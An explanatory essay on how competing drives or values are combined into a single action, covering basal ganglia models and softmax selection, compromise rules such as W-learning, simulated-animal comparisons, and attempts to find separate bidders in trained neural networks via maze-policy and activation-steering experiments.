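In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), Prescott, Montes González and colleagues used the robot and cylinders again and varied λ. They first ran 90 two-minute trials, five at each of 18 levels of λ. They counted a trial as a success if the robot found and followed a wall and later delivered a cylinder.

| Dopamine level (λ) | Successful trials | Typical behaviour |
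|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.12 | None | Slow movement or none |
| 0.15 and 0.18 | Some | Actions sometimes stopped too early |
| 0.20 to 0.28 | All 30 | Clean selection about nine times in ten |
| 0.31 to 0.43 | Most at the lower levels, fewer at the higher | Losing actions leaked into the winner |
| 0.46 | None | Could not grasp cylinders |

At the lowest level, the robot's drives were strong enough to make it move, but it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, compared with 2 seconds at intermediate levels. This resembles Parkinson's disease, in which the striatum loses dopamine and patients move slowly or struggle to start moving. Strong stimuli can sometimes overcome this in animals, and greater salience helped the robot too. At a λ of 0.15, the robots that succeeded had taken longer to find their first cylinder (about 67 seconds, against 52 for those that failed), so they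 were hungrier when they tried to pick it up.

At high levels the pattern reversed. Successful robots at 0.40 and 0.43 had found a cylinder after about 37 seconds, and unsuccessful ones after 63. The longer search made the unsuccessful robots hungrier, which made several actions urgent at once, and because inhibition was already weak, the robots selected more than one.

In a simulation of the circuit without a robot, raising λ, the dopamine level, made selection cleaner up to about 0.22 and messier after that. Dopamine in this model therefore differs from β, the number that makes a softmax more or less decisive, because raising β always concentrates more probability on the top-scoring action.

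The leaks also made the robot switch actions sooner, which nobody could have predicted from the circuit alone. Prescott and colleagues ran another 90 trials in which a filter gave the winner a gating signal of 1 and all the losers 0. With λ at 0.31 or above, the unfiltered robot left the wall to look for cylinders after about 32 seconds, compared with 45 for the filtered one. Stray commands from the cylinder-seeking system had nudged it off course until it lost contact with the wall. Wall-following then lost much of its salience, and the robot switched. So a losing action can cause a switch by disrupting the winner, before it is salient enough to win on its own. At the two values of λ where this was worst, 0.40 and 0.43, the robot went through about 21 bouts of action to complete a sequence that needs only seven.

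### A softmax made of neurons

Rafal Bogacz noticed that the same wiring could carry out a statistical procedure. In his 2007 paper with Gurney, each channel represents a possible action, and the basal ganglia calculate the probability that it is the right one. *Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection* (Bogacz, Martin Moraud and colleagues, 2016) gives the full derivation.

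Let Lₖ be the total input from the cortex in favour of action k, Sₖ the activity of the subthalamic neurons for that action, and S the sum of Sₖ over all the actions. The external globus pallidus sends back an amount of inhibition G. The model assumes that

Sₖ = exp(Lₖ − G)

G = S − log S

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Sₖ = exp(Lₖ) × exp(−S) × S. Adding this up over all the actions gives

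S = S × exp(−S) × sum of exp(Lₖ)

S appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves exp(S) = sum of exp(Lₖ), or

S = log(sum of exp(Lₖ))

The activity of the subthalamic nucleus therefore settles at the logarithm of the sum by which a softmax divides. Each output channel receives S as excitation and Lₖ as inhibition, so its activity is

S − Lₖ = −log P(k)

where P(k) is the softmax probability of action k. The less active an output channel is, the more probable its action.

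In the doughnut example, the summed bids were 3 for eating it, 4 for eating half and 3 for leaving it. Their exponentials add up to about 94.8, so S is about 4.55. The pallidal inhibition is then 4.55 − log 4.55, or about 3.04. This gives the three groups of subthalamic neurons activities of about 0.96, 2.62 and 0.96, which add up to S, as they should. The output for eating half is 4.55 − 4, or 0.55, and exp(−0.55) is 58 per cent, the same probability that the additive model gave. If the cortical inputs are sums of gated bids, this circuit computes an additive-logit softmax.

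Real subthalamic neurons fit the first assumption well, since their firing rate rises exponentially with their input up to about 135 spikes per second. The second is harder to satisfy, because S − log S is a complicated function for a single type of neuron to compute. Bogacz and colleagues argue that two types of pallidal neuron, which differ in their connections and in how they respond to input, could together approximate it. That makes the model more plausible, but they reached this idea by looking for cells that could compute a function the theory already required.

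### From probabilities to choices

The additive model uses the 58 per cent as the chance of eating half, but in the circuit modelled by Bogacz and colleagues it is a degree of confidence. That circuit triggers an action only when the action's probability passes a threshold. Until then, the thalamus sends the probabilities back to the cortex as a starting point, and new evidence shifts them.

In their example, a rat hears a series of tones and has to press one of two levers. Low tones make up 70 per cent of the tones when the left lever is correct and 30 per cent when the right one is. The probability that the left lever is correct is 70 per cent after one low tone, 84 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the rat would press the left lever after the third. As the required accuracy approaches 100 per cent, no other procedure reaches the same accuracy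 faster on average.

Repeating the doughnut bids has a similar effect. If they count in full at each step, the probability of eating half rises from 58 to 79 and then 91 per cent, so with a 90 per cent threshold the agent always eats half. The softmax then acts as a slow winner-take-all rule, and the agent's behaviour varies only if its bids change.

In *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain*, Caballero, Humphries and Gurney (2018) compared a related algorithm's decisions with those of monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and looked towards one of two or four targets to report which way most of the dots were going. Given signals like those recorded in the monkeys' visual cortex, the algorithm decided faster than the monkeys did. Caballero and colleagues inferred that the monkeys lose some of the information in these signals, so they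 weakened the simulated signals by the amount needed to explain the monkeys' reaction times on correct trials.

The close match on correct trials is therefore to be expected. The weakened algorithm also took about as long as the monkeys on trials they got wrong, which is better evidence because the researchers hadn't used those trials in the adjustment. The study supports the idea that brains add up evidence and compare options, but it didn't test whether they add up hunger and fear in the same way, because the monkeys had only one goal, to get the answer right.

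### What does a channel stand for?

So far each channel has stood for a single action, such as eating half the doughnut, but it could also stand for a whole behaviour, such as feeding. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the brain makes selections at several levels. One part of the striatum might select the general course of action, such as replenishing energy. Another would then select a way of doing that, and a third would select the movements. They leave open exactly what each part selects, and the answer would change the model's predictions.

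Suppose one channel stands for satisfying appetite and another for looking after health. Each channel's salience is its value's highest bid, which is 3 for both. A softmax over the two channels gives each value control half the time, and the value in control then chooses among the three options by its own softmax. This is the mixture described earlier, in which the agent chooses to eat half 26 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent.

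If skipping lunch doubles appetite's bids, the two versions differ more. With a channel for each action, the agent is equally likely to eat the whole doughnut or half of it, at 49 per cent each. With a channel for each value, appetite takes control 95 per cent of the time, and the agent eats the whole doughnut 84 per cent of the time and half of it 13 per cent. With the same wiring, then, the agent often compromises in the first version but mostly follows the higher-bidding value in the second. Evidence that the basal ganglia contain a competition would therefore not be enough to show whether an animal with mixed motives will compromise.

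One experiment gives some evidence about the size of the competing units at the lowest level. When researchers used a drug to silence output neurons in a rat's substantia nigra, the rat couldn't resist turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and biting it, but it still coordinated its head and mouth well. This suggests that the basal ganglia allow or prevent the bite, while circuits elsewhere control the movements involved. The experiment doesn't show whether, at higher levels, hunger and fear compete as wholes or each send bids for particular actions.

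### Bids as money or as evidence

The writer Scott Alexander has described the same competition in terms of evidence instead of bids. When a predator approaches a lamprey, a simple fish, one region of its brain might be said to make a very high bid for fleeing. In Alexander's description, the region has very strong evidence that fleeing is the best action, and the basal ganglia weigh this against the evidence for other actions.

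For a single choice, the two readings can be mathematically identical. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence, and taking logarithms turns this into addition:

log P(action is best, given the evidence) = log prior + log likelihood − a constant

If a value's bid is the log-likelihood of its evidence, adding bids is the same as updating beliefs. The auction is then one way of doing the Bayesian calculation, so finding either in the brain wouldn't rule out the other.

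The two readings differ in what should change a bid. If bids are evidence, two systems that respond to the same whiff of wolf share that evidence, so it should count only once. On the auction reading, the two systems could have twice the influence of one. The readings also treat repetition differently. Three independent tones justify more confidence than one, but wanting a doughnut for three seconds isn't three times as good a reason to eat it as wanting it for one.

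The best action also depends on the stakes. Suppose the smell at the waterhole means there is a 10 per cent chance of a wolf. If the evidence is about whether a wolf is there, it favours staying to drink. But a deer that always stayed would meet a wolf on one visit in ten, and it can drink later. The evidence reading leads to sensible choices only if the hypothesis is that bolting is the best action, and working that out already requires weighing how bad it is to be eaten against how bad it is to go thirsty. Sotala's account represents the chance of a wolf as a probability and the stakes as a separate weight. That seems clearer, because learning that the wolf has left should change the probability, while becoming desperately thirsty should change the weight.

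### Choosing an action or setting its speed

The most serious challenge to all these models is that the basal ganglia might not choose actions. Joshua Dudman and John Krakauer argued in 2016 that they mainly control vigour, meaning how fast and how large a movement is. Some familiar evidence fits this view. Damage to the basal ganglia doesn't prevent animals from moving. Drugs that block dopamine can make animals respond slowly and give up early, at doses that leave them working towards the right goal. Even the evidence that Redgrave and colleagues cite for a common currency is ambiguous, because the signal's overall strength in a monkey's motor cortex affected when the monkey moved rather than where.

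However, slow movement isn't decisive evidence, because the selection models predict it too. In the robot, a half-open gate selects an action but halves the strength of its commands. Experiments that change what an animal does provide better evidence. In one study that Prescott and colleagues cite, activating certain output neurons in rats stopped them licking but didn't stop them blinking or moving their whiskers. A general loss of vigour should have affected all three. However, the study tested blocking an action, which is different from choosing between two available ones.

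In a 2012 experiment by Lung-Hao Tai and colleagues, mice chose between a left port and a right port, and the researchers used light to activate neurons on one side of the striatum. Activating D1 neurons made the mice choose the port on the opposite side more often, and activating D2 neurons had the reverse effect. The change looked like a fixed addition to the value of one action, as the additive model would predict if the light added to that action's bid. The effect was much weaker when the light came on after the mouse had started to move.

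A defender of the vigour account could reply that making one movement more vigorous might help it start first, though extra vigour that is specific to one action and arrives before the choice is hard to distinguish from a bid. The two accounts differ on what the basal ganglia do while an animal is still deciding. Activity there should already favour one action over another if the basal ganglia are where the competition happens, but should be much the same whichever action is ahead if they only set vigour or urgency.

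In a 2017 paper, David Thura and Paul Cisek examined this in monkeys. The monkeys watched tokens jump one at a time to one of two targets and had to guess which would end up with more. Activity in the motor areas of the cortex followed the changing evidence for each target. Activity in the globus pallidus reflected a growing urgency to decide, not the evidence, until the monkey was committing to a target. It began to distinguish between the targets only at that point.

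This is hard to reconcile with the model of Bogacz and colleagues, in which the output nuclei represent the probability of each action throughout the decision. But the experiment with mice suggests that the striatum has some influence on which action wins. It may bias a competition that takes place mostly in the cortex. The monkeys' task also involved uncertain evidence about a single reward, so the basal ganglia might play a larger role when an animal has to choose between food and safety.

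If Thura and Cisek are right, the additive model could still describe the animal's choices, with the cortex adding up the bids and the basal ganglia setting how large a lead an action needs before the animal takes it. Urgency would then affect all the values at once, so a hurried animal would act on smaller differences between bids and make more mistakes, even though the gates had not changed relative to one another.

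## When values conflict, does one win or do they compromise?

A conflict between values can end in three ways. The agent may take the action that is best by one value, as when the agent with the doughnut eats all of it. It may compromise on an action that is not the best by any one value but is fairly good by all of them, such as eating half. Or it may average the actions that are best by each value and do something that serves none of them, like a deer that runs into the wall between two open doors.

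When the winning value takes control, as in pure subsumption, the agent always takes the action that scores highest on that value. Adding bids or multiplying probabilities leads to a compromise if some middle option scores highly enough on every value. A useless average of the options is mostly a risk for agents that combine movements instead of bids.

### Two doors and a wall

Suppose a deer is in a barn when a dog comes in behind it. One door is 30° to the deer's left, toward a stream, and another is 30° to its right, toward the herd. Thirst draws the deer to the left door and its wish for company to the right. If each value supplies only a heading and the deer follows the average, it runs straight ahead into the wall between the doors.

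Bids contain more information than headings because they score every option. If each value bids 3 for the door it favors, 2 for the other door (which is still a way out) and 0 for the wall, the totals are 5, 5 and 0, so the deer leaves by one of the doors.

Adding bids can still produce an average if the bids have the wrong shape. Suppose value i prefers heading xᵢ, and its bid for any heading x is −kᵢ × (x − xᵢ)². The total is then highest at

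x = (k₁x₁ + k₂x₂) ÷ (k₁ + k₂)

When two bids favour doors 60° apart, the direction with the best combined score is a weighted average of the two favourites. With equal weights, it points at the wall between the doors. These bids treat an error of 60° as four times as bad as one of 30°, so missing both doors by 30° scores better than reaching one and missing the other by 60°.

A bid that falls quickly and then levels off, such as exp(−(x − xᵢ)² ÷ 2s²), gives a different result. Here s sets how far the heading x can be from the target xᵢ before the bid becomes small. The sum of two such bids has one peak, midway between the targets, if they are no more than 2s apart, and two peaks if they are farther apart. If s is 30°, the best heading for targets 60° apart is straight between them, but targets 70° apart give two best headings, each about 28° from the middle. A slightly wider angle therefore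 makes the agent favor one target instead of compromising. For doors in a wall, s should be small, because a heading that is slightly off misses the door.

### Animals and people with two targets

Real animals make a similar switch. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* (Vivek Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which flies, locusts and young zebrafish moved towards targets in virtual reality. An animal far from two targets headed between them. The angle between the targets widened as it approached, and at a certain point the animal turned abruptly towards one. With three targets, it tended to eliminate one and then choose between the other two. The paper explains this with a model in which groups of neurons excite one another when they favour similar directions and otherwise inhibit one another. That model is more detailed than a sum of two bids,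 but both predict a sudden switch.

Heading for the middle adds little distance at first. Suppose an animal sees two bushes 100 paces ahead, one 10 paces to the left and the other 10 paces to the right. Walking straight to one takes 100.5 paces. Walking down the middle for 50 paces and then turning takes 101, but lets the animal delay its choice. If another animal strips the chosen bush when the walker is halfway there, switching to the other bush brings the direct walk to 102.5 paces, while the middle route still takes 101. The middle route is therefore shorter on average only if the chance of losing the chosen bush by the halfway point is above about 25 per cent, and it never saves more than 1.5 per cent of the walk.

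Frederick Crabbe (2007) tested how much compromise helps in *Compromise strategies for action selection*, using a simulated animal whose targets could disappear. The best possible strategy steered between targets, but it was only slightly better than committing to one. Crabbe suggested that compromise is more useful in choosing between broad courses of action than in choosing individual movements. An earlier paper by Crabbe, which Bryson, Prescott and Seth included in *Modeling Natural Action Selection* (2005), deals with goals that rule actions out, such as avoiding a hazard.

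People also seem to blend their targets. Chericoni, Fine and colleagues, in *Neural basis of compositional control* (2026), had 50 healthy volunteers and 19 epilepsy patients use a joystick to chase fleeing squares around a screen. The faster squares were worth more points, and each trial ended when the player caught one or 20 seconds had passed. The researchers modelled a player's movement as

movement = w × (movement to catch prey 1) + (1 − w) × (movement to catch prey 2)

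The researchers counted a player as committed to one prey when w was above 0.85 or below 0.15. Players spent around 40 per cent of the time between these thresholds. The researchers compared this blended model with two alternatives, one in which the player chases one prey at a time and one in which the player steers by a blend of the two preys' positions. The blended model had an average probability of 84 per cent.

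The estimate of 40 per cent depends on how well the model recovers w from joystick movements. In simulations where Chericoni and colleagues knew the true w, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.57 with it, so some of the apparent blending may be error. Both prey also served the same goal of scoring points, so the experiment is better evidence about combining movements than about combining values such as hunger and fear, which might compete differently.

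### Bidding what you stand to lose

Most of the rules so far ask how much a value wants an action. Mark Humphrys proposed that a value should instead bid what it stands to lose if another value gets its way. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, called this W-learning. If Qᵢ is value i's long-run estimate for an action, its bid against the current leader is

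Wᵢ = Qᵢ(i's favourite action) − Qᵢ(the leader's favourite action)

In the original version, each value learns this loss from what happens when another value is in control, so it doesn't need any information about what the other values' actions mean. In the negotiated version, all the values share a set of actions and can calculate their losses immediately. A random value starts as leader with a bid of zero. The value with the greatest loss replaces it if that loss exceeds the leader's bid, and this repeats until no value can replace the leader.

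An animal can make small detours if each of its values bids what it would lose by not getting its preferred action. Suppose thirst rates the direct path to a stream at 1.1 and a path past some berries at 1, while hunger rates them at 0 and 0.9. If each value bids its highest rating, thirst wins and the animal ignores the berries. If each bids the difference between its two ratings, hunger bids 0.9 and thirst bids only 0.1, so the animal takes the path past the berries, which is best for hunger and almost as good for thirst as the direct path.

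Permanently raising hunger's ratings would also get the animal to the berries. But Humphrys points out in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* that this would backfire when the animal is heading for food and should make a small detour to drink. A value that causes detours in some situations should allow them in others.

In the doughnut example, each value loses 3 if the agent takes the other's favourite, and only 1 if it eats half. Humphrys's main rules treat these losses differently:

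| Rule | Both gates at 1 | Appetite's gate at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The highest single bid wins | Eat it or leave it | Eat it |
| Negotiated W-learning | Eat it or leave it | Eat it |
| Make the worst loss as small as possible | Eat half | Eat half |
| Make the total bid as high as possible | Eat half | Eat it |

In negotiated W-learning with equal gates, suppose appetite takes the lead first. Health would lose 3, so it bids 3 and takes over. Appetite would now lose 3 too, but that only equals health's bid, so health keeps the lead and the agent leaves the doughnut. Whichever value leads first loses, and the agent never eats half, because neither value suggests it. Humphrys's *Full list of action selection methods* separates rules that search every action from rules that consider only the values' suggestions. Even when values bid their losses, a compromise that no value suggests is possible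 only under the first kind of rule.

The rule that minimises the worst loss comes from Humphrys's *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*. It searches every action, and as appetite's gate rises, it keeps compromising for longer than addition does. Addition switches from eating half the doughnut to eating all of it at a gate of 2. Minimising the worst loss switches at 3, when appetite's loss from eating half equals health's loss from eating it all.

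The two rules differ most when many values oppose one. Suppose fear would lose 10 if a deer stayed at the waterhole, and six other values would each lose 2 if it left. Leaving would lose 12 in total, so a rule that adds up the bids keeps the deer there. A rule that minimises the worst single loss makes it leave. Humphrys worried that a majority could outvote a value facing a loss it could never recover from. But under his alternative, a hundred values losing 0.4 each count for less than one losing 0.5, which seems just as hard to defend when the losses are ordinary. Both rules still need a way to convert one value's losses into another's.

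### A house robot with too many jobs

Humphrys compared several of these rules in a simulated house robot. It had to put out fires, vacuum dirt, watch strangers, stay out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. Putting out a fire earned 5 points and picking up dirt earned 1, while getting in the family's way cost 1. The robot also lost points while a fire burned or a stranger went unwatched. The best version of each method scored:

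| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for all the jobs | 6.3 |
| Hand-written fixed priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each value using only its own senses | 13.4 |
| A learned switch between values | 13.6 |
| W-learning, each value sensing everything | 14.9 |
| The highest single bid wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

Fixed priorities did badly because they rarely let the robot do one job on the way to another. Negotiated W-learning had an advantage over ordinary W-learning because its bids could change with the competition. In the version of ordinary W-learning with limited senses, the smoke-seeking value made the same bid whenever the smoke was in a given direction, whether or not the dirt-seeking value was bidding to go the same way.

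Bidding losses is less clearly better than bidding the highest rating, which came second. Humphrys thinks that this robot seldom needed the kind of detour that would make the two rules choose differently. Its jobs mostly involved moving in some direction, so when one value lost little by taking a detour, the other usually lost little by not taking it. He also ran a separate search under each rule for the best strength for each value, so some of the differences in results might come from the search.

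More importantly, he didn't test the two rules that can choose an action no value suggested. The experiment is good evidence against fixed priorities in this house, but it provides little evidence about whether compromise is better than a well-chosen winner.

### A simulated animal with six problems

Toby Tyrrell had already investigated that question more directly in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993). He built a simulated world in which a small animal had to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards, keep clean, sleep in its den and mate. Its score was its genetic fitness, measured by how often it mated before it died. Tyrrell tested five mechanisms for choosing the animal's actions, running each 6,600 times, spread over four versions of the world.

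The winner extended a design by Rosenblatt and Payton in which every need sends support or opposition down to every relevant action, and nothing is decided until the actions compete. Suppose an animal has food to the west and a hazard nearby, and the safest direction is south. A mechanism that first selects one need would select safety and move the animal south. Tyrrell's mechanism would move it west, which is nearly as safe and brings it closer to the food.

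This animal averaged 8.3 across the four worlds. One that followed its strongest drive averaged 6.2, and one with a rigid hierarchy, which selected a need and then an action for it, averaged 6.1. A version of Lorenz's hydraulic model averaged 2.7, partly because its reservoirs gradually stopped matching the animal's real needs. A network by Pattie Maes averaged 0.25.

However, the ability to compromise wasn't enough. A simpler version of the winning design could also compromise but scored zero, because it didn't favour eating the food in front of it over looking for more. Tyrrell fixed this by adding penalties for delay and uncertainty and by changing how the mechanism combined its inputs.

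Joanna Bryson later challenged the result in the same simulated world. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, controlled the animal with a system called Edmund, which attends to one need at a time. Needs have priorities and triggers, and some lose their turn for a while after acting so that others can take over. The mean scores were:

| World | Strongest drive | Rigid hierarchy | Tyrrell's winner | Bryson's Edmund |
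|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.4 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Altered perception | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Poorer navigation | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 8.8 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 11.2 |

Edmund won in three worlds and lost in the fourth, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. When Bryson made food scarcer, Edmund's lead in the standard world grew to 8.2 against 4.8. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's winner.

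This is good evidence that an animal can do well without considering every need at every moment, but it doesn't quite show that compromise is useless. Bryson had to change how Edmund picked a direction when chasing mates, because it kept running into other animals and off cliffs. Edmund therefore pursued one need at a time but still took dangers into account when it steered. Bryson also raised Edmund's average score by 25 per cent by trying thousands of random settings for six of its thresholds, but ran Tyrrell's animal with its original settings. Careful tuning can clearly matter as much as the choice of rule.

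### Dithering

Nearly equal bidders cause a problem that appears only over a series of choices. Suppose a meadow and a stream are five minutes' walk apart. A deer's hunger and thirst each rise by 1 point a minute, but eating lowers hunger by 3 points a minute, and drinking lowers thirst at the same rate. The deer always attends to the greater need.

If the deer starts in the meadow with both needs at 10, a minute of eating leaves hunger at 7 and thirst at 11, so it sets off for the stream. It arrives five minutes later with hunger at 12 and thirst at 16. Two minutes of drinking change these to 14 and 10, so it walks back. The deer spends five minutes walking for every two it spends eating or drinking, and both needs keep growing until it dies, even though there is plenty of food and water within sight.

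Persistence solves this if the deer's current activity gets a large enough bonus. With a bonus of p points, the deer switches only when the other need is more than p points greater. During each stay, the gap between the needs therefore has to shift by 2p, from p points in one direction to p points in the other. The gap changes by 4 points a minute, so a stay lasts p ÷ 2 minutes. The deer has to stay at least five minutes each time to keep its needs from growing, so the bonus must be at least 10 points.

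In an additive model, persistence acts like one more value that always bids for whatever the agent is already doing. The feedback loop in the simulated basal ganglia circuit gave the current action a similar bonus. People in the prey experiment also showed signs of persistence, since they became less likely to switch the longer they had been chasing one prey.

A bonus that is too large is dangerous. If it applies against every rival, a deer with a bonus of 20 will keep drinking until fear exceeds thirst by 20 points. Tyrrell therefore lists both persistence and the ability to interrupt for something urgent among the requirements for a good mechanism. A modeller could meet both by making the bonus smaller when the rival is fear, or by letting a predator raise the gate on fear far enough to overcome the bonus.

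### Can a winner-take-all rule be robust?

Small changes in bids can also cause large changes in behaviour. *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable if the highest bidder always wins. The paper models which of the brain's representations becomes conscious. Each module has a score, and only one module at a time can broadcast its content to the rest of the brain.

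Exact efficiency here means giving the place to the highest scorer with probability 1, and robustness means continuity, so the probabilities never jump when the scores change smoothly. The proof needs only two serious competitors, one with a score of 0 and the other with a score of x. An exactly efficient rule gives the second competitor a probability of 0 when x is slightly below 0 and 1 when x is slightly above 0. The probability therefore jumps at the tie, so no rule can have both properties.

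The proof also applies to values that bid for control of an agent. When appetite and health are nearly tied, a tiny change in either can switch the agent from leaving the doughnut to eating all of it. A softmax avoids this jump by sometimes letting the lower bidder win.

But robustness in this sense is a weak requirement. A softmax with a β of 1,000 is continuous, yet moving one action's score from 0.01 below its rival's to 0.01 above raises its probability from 0.005 to 99.995 per cent, which is almost a jump in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that jumps are harmful. If two actions have the same total bid, an agent that adds its bids can switch between them without reducing that total.

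The theorem does not rule out compromise either, which can make behaviour change gradually without any randomness. An agent that follows the average of two headings turns smoothly as the gates change. But an agent that turns smoothly from one door to another must point at the wall for some settings of the gates. Randomising between the doors avoids this, because the probabilities change smoothly while the agent always heads for a door.

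Drousiotis and colleagues also show that sharper competition (a higher β) can favour the wrong module. In their model, modules can raise their scores through effort, which carries a penalty. Suppose a student is trying to solve a maths problem while worrying about an awkward conversation. The maths is worth 1 and the worry 0.8, and the penalty for effort e is e² ÷ 2 for the maths module but only 0.4 times as much for the worry. The maths is more likely to become conscious when β is below 0.8, and the worry is more likely to when β is above 0.8, because a higher β makes extra effort more rewarding and the worry is penalised less for it. This result applies to an agent's values only if they can increase their own bids, which they can't do when bids are fixed, as in the doughnut example.

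Persistence is another way to handle ties. The theorem covers rules that depend only on the current scores, whereas a rule with persistence also depends on which value won last. The agent still switches suddenly, but only once a rival value has a clear lead, so small fluctuations around a tie no longer change the agent's behavior.

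## Can separate bidders be found inside a trained neural network?

Unlike the deer, robots and simulated animals in the earlier comparisons, a trained neural network doesn't come with its values labelled. It has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and behaviour. Behaviour reveals only the total logit of each action, up to a constant, so anyone looking for bidders has to infer them from those totals.

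### Another way to divide the doughnut

With both gates at 1, appetite and health give totals of 3 for eating the doughnut, 4 for eating half and 3 for leaving it. But suppose the agent has neither value. Instead it has generosity, which favours eating half because a friend gets the rest, and neatness, which dislikes the crumbs from cutting:

| Action | Generosity's bid | Neatness's bid | Total |
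|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the doughnut | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Eat half | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave it | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The totals are the same, so the probabilities are too. There are infinitely many other splits, as the theorem of Lee, Kondor and Ngo implies for any single decision.

Suppose that, in a second situation, the agent has skipped lunch and eats the whole doughnut much more often than it leaves it. Generosity and neatness can't explain this, because each bids equally for those two actions and changing their gates can't make one action more likely than the other. Appetite and health explain it with a change to one gate.

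However, even a complete record of the agent's behaviour in every situation wouldn't single out appetite and health. Let moderation bid 3, 4 and 3 for the three actions, and let indulgence bid 3, 0 and −3. If a is the gate on appetite and h is the gate on health, then for every action

a × appetite + h × health = ((a + h) ÷ 2) × moderation + ((a − h) ÷ 2) × indulgence

The two pairs of values therefore predict the same behaviour whatever a and h are. Indulgence needs a negative gate whenever health's gate is the larger. Forbidding negative gates therefore rules out this split, but other splits remain possible.

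A modeller needs further reasons to prefer one split. A good split has few bidders, and its gates predict behaviour in situations that the modeller didn't use to fit them. It should also be possible to alter each bidder separately. Skipping lunch changes only appetite's gate if the split is between appetite and health, but it changes both gates if the split is between moderation and indulgence. A drug that suppressed the appetite bidder without affecting the health bidder would be stronger evidence for the first split, because it would act directly on one proposed bidder.

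Baker's standard in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, that a compact and consistent function from contexts to bids must predict what the agent does, covers the first two of these. Baker also suggested a way to look inside the network. If a shard has the most bidding power in certain contexts, the activations that belong to it should be highest there. (Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes from each input, while its parameters stay fixed.)

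### Cheese or the corner

The first detailed search used almost exactly the agent Baker had imagined. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block at the top right. In later tests, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

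Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They predicted the outcome from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes not used for fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so the predictions made nearly two fifths fewer errors.

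The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each of the three distances grew. The straight-line distance is the most informative about what kind of agent this is, because a good planner with one goal should consider how many steps away the cheese is but has no reason to consider its distance through walls. Straight-line distance did seem to affect the network, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates cheese-seeking. But removing that distance from the model lowered its accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and the researchers were less confident about its effect than about the effect of steps.

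This is a partial success by Baker's standard, because four fitted numbers compress thousands of choices but mispredict more than one in six. The method, logistic regression, assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the distances, as they would be if the distances set the gates in an additive model. The fit doesn't confirm that assumption, because a network that switched abruptly from one goal to the other could produce similar results if its switching threshold varied with factors other than the distances.

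About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

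If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should have been close to zero, so they must carry other information too. A control with 11 randomly chosen channels supports the main finding. On average over every square of 30 mazes, swapping the random channels changed the network's move probabilities about as much whether or not the cheese was in the same place, whereas the cheese's location clearly mattered when the 11 cheese channels were swapped.

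Mini and colleagues could also send the network to places with no cheese. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, in a single channel, often made the network go to the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The network was hardest to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the top right.

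### What the maze leaves open

The experiments show that the network's goals depend on context and that it represents the location of one of those goals, but they don't isolate a corner-seeking circuit. The researchers made a "top-right vector" by subtracting the network's activations in an ordinary maze from its activations in a version with a path to the extreme top-right square. Adding this vector to the activations at the same point attracted the network to the corner. But a vector that increases a behaviour doesn't necessarily correspond to the part of the network that normally produces it.

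The results also don't show that the two goals' bids add up. Subtracting a "cheese vector" (the activations with cheese minus those without) made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. For the top-right vector, only adding it worked. If each vector simply turned a gate up or down, adding and subtracting it should both usually have an effect.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have worked by stopping the network from detecting the cheese, not by weakening its drive to reach it. Similarly, a deer with a blocked nose will drink calmly near a wolf it can't smell, even though it is still as afraid of wolves as before.

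In one example, the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at once. The network ignored the cheese and also went farther into the corner, so the two effects combined. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether the effects add, but both changes pushed the network away from the cheese and towards the corner. A proper test would set the two vectors against each other and check whether the change in the log-odds equals the sum of the changes each causes alone.

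### Adding traits to a language model

Researchers have since tried many more combinations in language models, using the same kind of vector. They average a model's activations over responses that show a trait, such as sarcasm, and subtract the average over responses that don't. They then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes something new, which is called steering.

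Sometimes the effects combine almost perfectly. In *PERSONA* (2026), a model's unsteered responses scored 63.3 for inventiveness and 13.0 for nervousness. Used alone, an "inventive" vector raised inventiveness to 88.4 and a "nervous" vector raised nervousness to 45.6. Adding both vectors gave 87.9 and 44.8. But these two vectors were nearly at right angles, and a character can easily be both inventive and nervous, so there was little conflict to resolve.

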